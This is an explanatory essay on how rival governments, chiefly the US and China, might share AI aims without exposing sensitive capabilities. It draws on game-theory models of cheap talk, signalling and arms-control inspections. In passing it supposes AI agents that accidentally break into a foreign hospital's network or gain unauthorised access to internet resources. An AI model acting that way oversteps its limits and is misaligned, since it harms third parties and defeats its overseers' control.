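# Sharing AI aims between governments without revealing sensitive capabilities

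## What governments disclose about AI, and to whom

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But President Donald Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the US technological lead with China, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

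Governments that compete in AI know much less about each other's programmes than about their own, which is called an information asymmetry. Secrecy protects an advantage, since a rival cannot easily copy or prepare against what it has not seen. But it also leaves the rival guessing, and guesses about military matters have gone badly wrong before. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by the AI company OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, points to crises that escalated through misperception although neither side wanted them to, and to false alarms that nearly caused a nuclear exchange.

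Guessing at other countries' AI plans can also do harm without a crisis. In a 2021 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described a possible "race to the bottom" on safety, in which countries field AI systems without enough testing because they fear that others will field theirs first.

Before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The risk to each side depends mostly on what the transparency would cover, which the phrase leaves open.

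### Six kinds of disclosure

A government could share six kinds of information about its military AI with others. The examples for aims and rules below are real; the rest are illustrations.

1. Aims: what the government wants from AI. In 2019 the US Department of Defense published a summary of its AI strategy, which named leadership in military ethics and AI safety as a focus.
2. Rules for use: what its forces may and may not do with AI. In 2024 the United States and China both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
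3. Safety practices: how it tests and guards its systems. An air force might describe the trials that a target-recognition program has to pass before pilots rely on it.
4. Incidents: accidents and misuse. A navy might report that a software fault sent one of its uncrewed boats into another state's waters.
5. Capabilities: what a system can do, and how well. A navy might say what share of submarines its sonar-analysis model detects, and at what distance.
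6. Methods: how the developers built the system, including the data, the code, the hardware and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. For the sonar model these would include the recordings it learned from and the file of weights itself.

A statement of aims is a government's account, public or private, of its aims and its rules for using AI. Capability information consists of facts about capabilities and methods.

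Information about AI generally becomes more sensitive as it moves from aims to methods, because a rival can do more with it. A rival that learns only an aim has nothing to build or counter. A rule for use is slightly more useful to an enemy. If a human has to approve every strike, for example, an opponent can try to act before the approval comes. This is a practical concern, as China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

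Disclosing capabilities gives a rival a concrete advantage. A navy that knows the range at which another country's model can detect its submarines can keep them beyond that range or send them where the model fails. Disclosing methods could let a rival acquire the system itself. Model weights are the extreme case, because anyone who copies the file has a working model and needs only the hardware to run it, not the data, computing time and years of trial and error that went into training it.

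Safety practices sit fairly low on this scale because AI safety research is to some extent separate from research on what models can do, as Shoker and colleagues explain. A model's ability to give information about nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. Researchers can often publish how they test the refusal without publishing how they gave the model its knowledge. Commercial laboratories have released safety tests on this basis. Governments also seem to find safety practices easiest to share. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

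The ranking has exceptions. An honest incident report can expose a capability. For example, a government that admits its AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign hospital's network also reveals that the agent can break into such networks. Companies also freely advertise some capabilities, because customers want to know what they are buying. The ranking holds best for systems that armed forces have adapted to their own purposes, because nobody needs to advertise how those systems perform.

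### Forms of contact and their audiences

The risk of disclosing a fact depends on who hears it. A public statement, such as a speech, strategy paper or list of principles, reaches rivals, allies, the domestic public and companies at once, and a rival is not always the audience the speaker cares about most. When the US Department of Defense adopted its AI principles in 2020, requiring systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, it was also addressing its own defence community and the technology industry, as CNAS noted. Officials also learn from such principles what their government expects of them.

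In an official dialogue, representatives with a mandate from their governments meet, usually in private. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent were to establish the 2026 AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations and have held a first session. Only the rival's delegation hears the actual words. The public and most companies depend on the readout, the summary that each government publishes afterwards, while allies may get a private briefing. Readouts of the same meeting can differ. The White House announced in September that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI" in its own account.

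A hotline is a standing direct link between governments or armed forces for use in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each side decides what to disclose, and because only the other side is supposed to hear it, a leader can explain or concede something that would be awkward to say in front of voters or allies.

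A notification is a narrower form of disclosure, in which one government tells another about a specified event in an agreed format. The two sides decide in advance which events count and what the message must contain, so in principle nobody has to decide whether to report an event when it happens. The message goes to a designated office of the other government, and to other states if the agreement includes them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for an AI notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

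Governments use an incident channel to tell each other about serious AI accidents or misuse. The channel could be a hotline, a notification system or both, and the September agreement did not settle which. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what kinds of notification each side would give.

Diplomats call unofficial expert talks Track 2, to distinguish them from the official track. The participants are academics, retired officials and sometimes company researchers, who rarely attend talks between governments. They all speak for themselves. Governments hear the results from participants, and can take up the ideas they like and disown the rest. The public hears whatever the participants choose to publish. The Berkeley workshop of 2023 had some of these features, though it was not a meeting between rivals. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft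 contributed, some participants stayed anonymous, and the proceedings carry a notice that their claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation.

A government can use different forms of disclosure for different information. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed common guidelines for deploying the most advanced models, an emergency hotline, and a limited exchange of information about attempts to misuse AI. He made the proposals in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his colleague Ryan Hass. The exchange would cover details such as attackers' prompts, the outputs they got and their suspected objectives. The guidelines could be public, but publishing the prompts would be unsafe because a list of requests that got past a model's safeguards would also help the next attacker.

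Many of these contacts are confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. The idea became prominent during the Cold War. CNAS lists four areas: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on military readiness and operations. Arms control goes further by requiring participating states to give up a weapon or some way of developing or using it. As Lonergan argues, the September agreement is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI development and includes no means of enforcement or verification.

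Such measures have a mixed record outside the Cold War. India and China had several for their disputed border but still clashed there in 2020. Both sides generally avoided firearms in those clashes, in keeping with earlier agreements, and CNAS judges that this probably reduced the number of deaths. Efforts to write similar measures for cyberspace have been hampered by a lack of agreement on basic definitions. That is a bad precedent for a channel between two governments that have not yet publicly defined its central term, "incident".

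### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles

During the Cold War, each superpower could check part of what the other said about its arsenal by photographing missile silos from orbit and counting them. Satellites can also photograph data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI models run, but the pictures don't show which model is running, what it can do or whom it serves. Because AI is software, copies of it can't be counted this way. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lying is easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

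Private companies also hold much of the knowledge, because they develop most of the leading AI models. A government can say what its own missiles do, but a ministry may learn of an AI accident only if the company reports it. If the company reports late, a government that promised prompt warning in good faith may be late too. Triolo told VOA that both governments would therefore first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

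Civilian and military users can also draw on the same frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and routine office work among the military uses of AI. A model that helps a business sort its documents may also help an intelligence service sort intercepted messages. Because frontier models have so many uses, observers can infer very little about an owner's intentions from its possession of one, but they can infer a fair amount from its possession of a missile. The overlap also makes disclosure riskier, since describing a commercial model's strengths and failures may reveal those of a military system. Existing forums are poorly suited to such a technology. As Shoker and colleagues point out, the UN talks on certain conventional weapons cover things that states have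 identified as weapons, and a general-purpose model is not obviously one.

AI capabilities also change within months, so a true statement about them can soon be out of date. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the debut of one model, Anthropic's Mythos, alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems, and revived discussion of an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, said that the Trump administration had shown little interest in the subject until then, and that this had changed "in the past few weeks".

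Developers also don't always know what their models can do. Shoker and colleagues observe that a model's capabilities are not obvious when its training ends, and that new ones are often found only in later testing. A government may therefore fail to disclose a capability because it doesn't know the capability exists, or give an assurance about a model in good faith and later find that it was wrong. A missile's owner, by comparison, has measured its range and can expect it to stay the same.

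### Three questions for each case

For each of the cases that follow, from the nuclear hotline of 1963 to the AI talks of 2026, this section asks what the governments shared, what they withheld, and why the receiver should have believed the message. Belief depends partly on whether the receiver can check the claim and partly on what it already thinks of the sender. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap, and even a sincere offer would meet the same suspicion.

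After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, a phrase that does not mention the military. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both versions.

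By Bessent's account, the governments shared a rule for using AI. They did not say which actions count as major or what a human has to do to be involved, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The hardest part is believing that the other side follows the rule, because a strike that an officer has considered and approved looks the same from the outside as one that a program ordered.

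## Why statements between rivals are vague

Washington and Beijing may have left "major military actions" undefined because they could not agree on a definition. But rivals also have reason to be vague about things they could describe exactly, because the other side might not believe the detail or might exploit it. Proof helps a government that fears disbelief, but it usually requires revealing more, which a government that fears exploitation wants to avoid.

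### Private information and bluffing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. He imagined two states bargaining over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it will win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

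If two rival states are each certain they would win a war, at least one is wrong. If they pooled what they knew about their forces, they would reach a common estimate and could find a bargain. Fearon therefore argues that a lack of information can't explain war by itself. Each state has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and he argues that states don't share it because they have an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions. It may also hide its strength so that a rival doesn't prepare, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

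Governments discount what rivals tell them because they know the rival may be bluffing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but such warnings had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

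Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan illustrates both reasons for vagueness. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. If they could have convinced the Russians of this, they might have won concessions without a war. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its own army. Explaining how Japan planned to win might have been more persuasive, but it would also have made the plan less likely to work.

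Critics accept much of this argument but dispute how much it explains. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon also describes a second cause of war that honesty cannot remove. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to be moderate later, so a declining rival may attack now even if both know everything about each other. A LessWrong forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both mechanisms to AI and argues that the second is the greater danger as one state approaches superintelligence. If so, clearer statements would remove only part of the risk.

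### How much words alone can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the receiver cannot check. In Fearon's bargaining model, cheap talk conveys nothing, because every state would make whichever announcement led its opponent to demand the least. But rivals often share some interests, such as avoiding an accidental war. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a sender can convey when its interests partly overlap with the receiver's.

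In the standard example, the truth is a number m, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Only the sender knows m. The receiver hears a message and chooses an action, which is also a number. The receiver wants the action to equal m and the sender wants it to equal m + b, so b measures the gap between their interests.

The model is abstract, and applying it to AI is only an illustration. Suppose m is how carefully a government tests its military AI. A rival wants to relax its own precautions exactly as far as that testing justifies, but the government wants the rival to relax them a little more.

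Exact reports would not stay credible for long. If the rival took them at face value, a government that wanted to overstate would add a fixed amount to the true figure. If the rival learned to subtract that amount, the government would add twice as much. Reports that give only a range can stay credible, because to overstate, the government must claim the next range up, which may raise the rival's estimate by more than the government wants.

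A government whose true value lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise governments close to the boundary would switch to the better one. A rival that hears a range acts at its midpoint. If the lower range has length L and the upper one has length K, the midpoints are L/2 below the boundary and K/2 above it. The government's preferred action is b above the boundary and must be halfway between the midpoints, so (K − L)/4 = b, which gives K = L + 4b. Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it.

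If there are N ranges and the first has length L, their total length is NL + 2N(N−1)b. This total must equal 1 and L must be positive, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

If b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the government can send at most three distinguishable messages. The first range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, and the next two are each 0.2 longer than the one before.

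| Message | True values it covers | Rival's action |
|---|---|---|
| "Some testing" | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 (about 0.07) |
| "Careful testing" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 (0.30) |
| "Very careful testing" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 (about 0.73) |

At the first boundary, 2/15 (about 0.133), the government wants the rival to act at about 0.183. The lowest message leads the rival to act at about 0.067, and the middle one at 0.3. Both are about 0.117 away from what the government wants, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

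The top message covers more than half of all possible values. A government with superb testing cannot distinguish itself through words from one with merely decent testing, because the second would use the same words. The three messages still remove about 81% of the rival's uncertainty, measured by variance. A vague statement can therefore be honest and useful, and the rival may not believe a more precise one.

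The number of messages falls quickly as interests diverge. A gap of 0.01 allows seven messages and a gap of 0.1 allows two. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the government can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more similar, if they settle on the most detailed set of messages available. They may not, because it is also stable for the sender to send uninformative messages and the receiver to ignore them. In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected part of the proof that such ranges exist and confirmed the theorem.

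The main objection to the model is that lying usually has consequences for the liar. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines senders who are worse off when they make false claims, and Fearon notes that states which deal with each other repeatedly may build reputations. A government that expects to deal with the same rival again has something to lose if the rival catches it lying. However, this restrains a government only if its lies are discovered, and lies about software often go undetected.

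Another objection is to the assumption that a single sender reports a single number. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that a receiver may be able to learn the whole truth when several senders report on a question with several dimensions. A government that hears about a rival's AI from companies and third countries as well as from the rival is somewhat closer to that situation.

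### Why the audience changes the message

A government's statement to a rival may also reach its own voters, legislature and allies. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied a speaker who knows which of two situations is true and can address two audiences together or separately. For each audience and situation, a score records how much the speaker gains if the audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, so a negative score means the speaker is tempted to lie. A private message is credible only if neither score with that audience is negative. A public message is credible only if the two audiences' combined score is not negative in either situation.

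Suppose a government knows whether its new military AI is weak or strong. It wants a foreign rival to think the system is strong, but it wants its own legislature to think the system is weak so that legislators will vote for more money.

| True situation | Score with rival | Score with legislature | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is weak | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| The system is strong | +3 | −1 | +2 |

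When the government speaks to each audience privately, neither should believe it, because each knows which way the government is tempted to lie. When it speaks to both publicly, the temptations cancel out and the government does best by telling the truth in both situations. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They also describe one-sided discipline, in which one relationship matters enough to the speaker to keep the speaker honest with both audiences.

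A second audience can also destroy credibility. Suppose a government would gain 1 by honestly telling a rival about an AI accident, because the rival would then not mistake it for an attack. If the government would lose 4 with its voters by admitting the accident, the total is −3 and it will not make the admission in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect subversion. They give the example of summit meetings, where leaders might do nothing but posture if every statement were public. This is a good argument for discussing accidents in closed talks, though some of what people say there may still be false.

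In the two-situation model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public. Later papers differ on how general this result is. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) reaches a similar result in an extended version of Crawford and Sobel's model. But *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) gives the speaker three possible types and finds cases in which private messages convey information while no public message is credible. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding an audience changes how people communicate.

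Farrell and Gibbons don't say what a listener should infer from the choice to meet privately. Their model also leaves out leaks. A diplomat who expects a confidential remark to appear in the press will probably word it as if speaking in public.

### Making a message expensive

A sender can overcome the limits of cheap talk with a costly signal, an act or message that a sender with other intentions would lose too much by imitating. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would be politically damaging at home to break. The last method means that a public statement is not always cheap talk.

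A government's sacrifice proves little unless an insincere government would lose more by making it. In an invented example, two governments each gain 10 points if a rival believes that they will not build autonomous weapons. One has no such plans and would lose 2 points by closing a development programme. The other wants the weapons and would lose 20. Only the first will close its programme, so a rival that sees the closure can infer that the government does not plan to build the weapons.

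The main difficulty with signalling resolve in a crisis is that the signal can cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mobilising troops is convincing because it creates a real risk of fighting, which a less determined state would be less willing to run. Signals of restraint avoid this problem, but they work only if the rival can see the sacrifice. A government that announces the end of a software programme may have kept a copy, so its rival has little reason to believe the announcement.

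### When proof helps the other side

A government could invite inspectors to check that it is keeping a promise, but they would see other things too. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off, because information that shows a state is complying can also help its rival militarily.

In one model of arms control, one state can invest in new weapons and another wants to stop it. Under a deal, the first state refrains and the second offers it better terms in return. If the second state detects cheating, it withdraws those terms and may respond with an arms build-up or an attack. For the deal to hold, the chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating, but inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

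In a simplified, invented example of how a deal can fail, one state promises not to train a military AI model in a certain data centre, and its rival sends inspectors.

- Cheating gains the first state 30 points if it goes undetected and costs it 20 if the inspectors find out. If p is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay once 20p is at least as large as 30(1 − p), which means that p must be at least 60%.
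- Keeping the deal is worth at most 50 points to the rival. Breaking it is worth 20 points plus the military value of whatever the inspectors have seen. This value is p times E, where E is the exposure: what complete access to the building would be worth to the rival. The arrangement is safe only while 20 + pE is no more than 50.

| Use of the data centre | Exposure (E) | Detection needed | Highest safe level | Deal possible? |
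|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly commercial work | 40 | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| Commercial and intelligence work | 60 | 60% | 50% | No |

The promise and the temptation to break it are the same in both rows, and only the value of the other secrets in the building differs. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, even with a great temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could safely allow as much inspection as necessary.

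One test of the argument covers three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that those low levels were acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them.

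In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but US officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American plants. Negotiators then narrowed the inspections and added a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military's secrecy mostly protected its own inefficiency. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

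Iraq and the United States never found such an arrangement. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, so the inspections endangered him personally.

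According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian products or close to other secrets. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar effect. AI models probably resemble cyber weapons in all of these ways. Civilian uses add a further obstacle because states do not want to limit valuable civilian technology to restrain its military use (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023).

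Some critics doubt that the design of inspections matters this much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. The 1987 treaty is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since two hostile states gave up a whole class of missiles. But the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, which supports the institute's more modest complaint that an agreement can remain in force after an opponent stops complying. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises the earlier problem that governments may lack the political will to start negotiating, in which case inspections never come up.

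An offer of transparency can also be a bid for advantage. In 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers open their skies to each other's aircraft. An article in the national security publication War on the Rocks notes that the plan promised Washington an intelligence windfall at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding the country's weakness. If Moscow refused, Washington could score a propaganda victory. Chinese officials who suspect a trap in American proposals on AI can point to this precedent.

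### When it pays to show a secret weapon

States sometimes reveal weapons they could have hidden, because a weapon cannot deter anyone who doesn't know it exists. But a weapon may stop working once everyone understands it. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective.

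In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine when a state in a long peacetime competition gains by revealing a secret capability. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to counter it is doubtful. A state that gives up one secret advantage may then be able to replace it, and the adversary may learn of the advantage without being able to remove it.

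For example, a government might have an AI system that finds security flaws in a rival's software. If the government revealed a particular flaw, it could no longer exploit that flaw once the rival repaired it. Revealing only that the system regularly finds such flaws would do less damage, since the rival would not know which ones to repair and the system could find more. But the rival might then inspect its software more carefully or build a similar system.

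Late in the Cold War, the United States revealed two secret aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, which are both case studies in Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*. An article in War on the Rocks counts both disclosures as successes and argues that such disclosures can lead an adversary to doubt its own plans and waste money on ineffective weapons. But it is hard to know how much of an adversary's spending a disclosure caused, since the adversary would have spent something on defence anyway.

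Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that Green and Long present too stark a choice. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical data of the missile and its sensors. Holmes adds that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. In *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raise the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of the technology to other states. This risk seems considerable for AI, because other developers who learn only that something is possible will know where to direct their efforts.

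### What a rival can infer from silence

A government that says nothing may still reveal information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed senders who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can check whatever they disclose. In these models, receivers treat silence as bad news.

Suppose a safety test has five possible scores, from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and everyone knows that each government has its result. If every government stayed silent, a rival would assume the average, 3. Governments with a 4 or a 5 would publish their scores. The rival would then assume that a silent government had a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so governments with a 3 would publish as well. The average for the rest would fall to 1.5, and governments with a 2 would publish. Only governments with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so the rival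 could infer that any silent government had scored a 1.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if the rival can't tell whether the government has a score to publish. Suppose there is an even chance that the government never ran the test. Governments that scored 3, 4 or 5 still publish their scores, but those that scored 1 or 2 can stay silent, because the rival can't distinguish them from governments that have no score. A rival that hears nothing should then assume an average score of about 2.6, so a government with a 2 does better by keeping quiet.

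Governments can easily keep this kind of silence about AI, since they may know little about their own companies' models and accidents. But Dye's argument is weaker when outsiders know that a government must have looked, because its ignorance is then less believable. For example, once a law requires companies to report serious accidents, a ministry can't so easily claim that it doesn't know about them.

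Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also assumes that disclosure does no harm beyond revealing a bad result. A government with an excellent score may keep quiet because publishing it would help a rival work out how the system performs. The rival cannot see this motive and may still assume the worst. Coe and Vaynman describe senior US officials making this mistake when they took Iraq's refusal to open certain sites as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam Hussein might also be worried about his own safety, but the officials' interpretation prevailed, and the United States invaded in 2003.

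## Public statements of AI aims

Governments often state their AI aims publicly by publishing strategies, endorsing declarations and describing their summits to the press. Most of these statements are weak evidence of a government's aims, because they are easy to make and rivals can verify very little of them. But some commit governments to more than others, and some have shaped later agreements.

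### American and Chinese strategies

*America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's July 2025 strategy, opens with a statement from Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan directs officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. Trump has kept to the same aim since. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

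The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is a memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to his department. He wants an "AI-first" force and lists projects to build it, including one for AI agents that would help commanders with tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a system does what its makers intend. In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report by Frudd (2026).

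Beijing can probably learn more from Hegseth's remark about risk than from any of the statements about leadership. A government usually wants its rival to think it tests its systems carefully, so an admission that speed comes first is easier to believe than a claim of caution. But Hegseth was urging on his own officials and may have exaggerated how much risk the department will accept.

The United States also publishes a rule for its own forces. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires weapon designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

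China has no known public counterpart to the directive or to Hegseth's memorandum. Its main public text on military AI is a position paper it submitted to UN weapons talks in December 2021. In it, China urges all countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It also wants weapons to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. Lonergan quotes its warning that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation". These are recommendations to every government, and China did not describe how its own forces follow them.

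A later Chinese paper shows how little "human control" might require. In 2022, China proposed to the same UN talks that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. These include lethality, no human intervention at any point in the mission, and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon that can be switched off lacks the last feature, so it would fall outside the ban even if it chose its own targets.

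China is as competitive as the United States in its domestic planning. Lonergan quotes an instruction in the five-year plan that began in 2026 to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party also called on the armed forces to speed up "intelligentisation", the Chinese military's word for adopting AI.

China addresses its proposals for global AI governance mainly to audiences other than the United States. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). When China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks with Washington, a foreign ministry spokesman stated an aim that would fit almost any policy,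 saying that the two countries should make AI contribute to "the progress of human civilization" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

None of these documents gives error rates, test results or combat performance for a military AI system. Such figures could help an opponent, but without them Chinese readers can't tell whether an American commitment to testing means two weeks of trials or two years, and American readers know just as little about China's testing.

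### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The most detailed international text that the United States has sponsored is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. It has no legal force. It contains ten measures, which include the following:

- States should review whether their military AI complies with international law.
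- Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, such as weapons.
- Forces should train personnel to understand a system's limits, so that they don't trust it too readily.
- Developers should test systems rigorously for well-defined uses, and keep testing them throughout their service lives.
- Forces should be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

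Under one of the declaration's measures, the methods, data and documentation behind a military AI system should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", meaning the state's own personnel. A government can therefore follow the whole declaration without showing a rival anything. This avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government has kept its word.

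The February version also asked states to keep humans involved in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The State Department removed this request from the November version, which more states later endorsed.

As of late November 2024, the department listed 58 endorsing states, including the United States. Most are American allies or partners. China, Russia and India are not on the list. Russia argues that the subject belongs in the existing UN talks on conventional weapons, and objects to smaller groups of states setting up parallel forums. China also prefers the UN, and its complaint about exclusive groups applies easily to a declaration drafted in Washington. These objections concern who writes the rules, so they do not show what either country would find hard to accept in the ten measures.

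A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, has tried to include more countries. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported its Call to Action, a general appeal for responsible use. The hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

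The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a Blueprint for Action, which covered human involvement, testing and legal responsibility in more detail. China sent a delegation but didn't endorse the blueprint, and its foreign ministry gave only a general account of China's position.

At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, according to Reuters. The United States and China declined. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. It also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to share.

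| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Support fell as the REAIM texts became more specific, though politics changed as well. Delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. This dilemma resembles the race to the bottom that Horowitz and Scharre feared.

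### The nuclear pledge of November 2024
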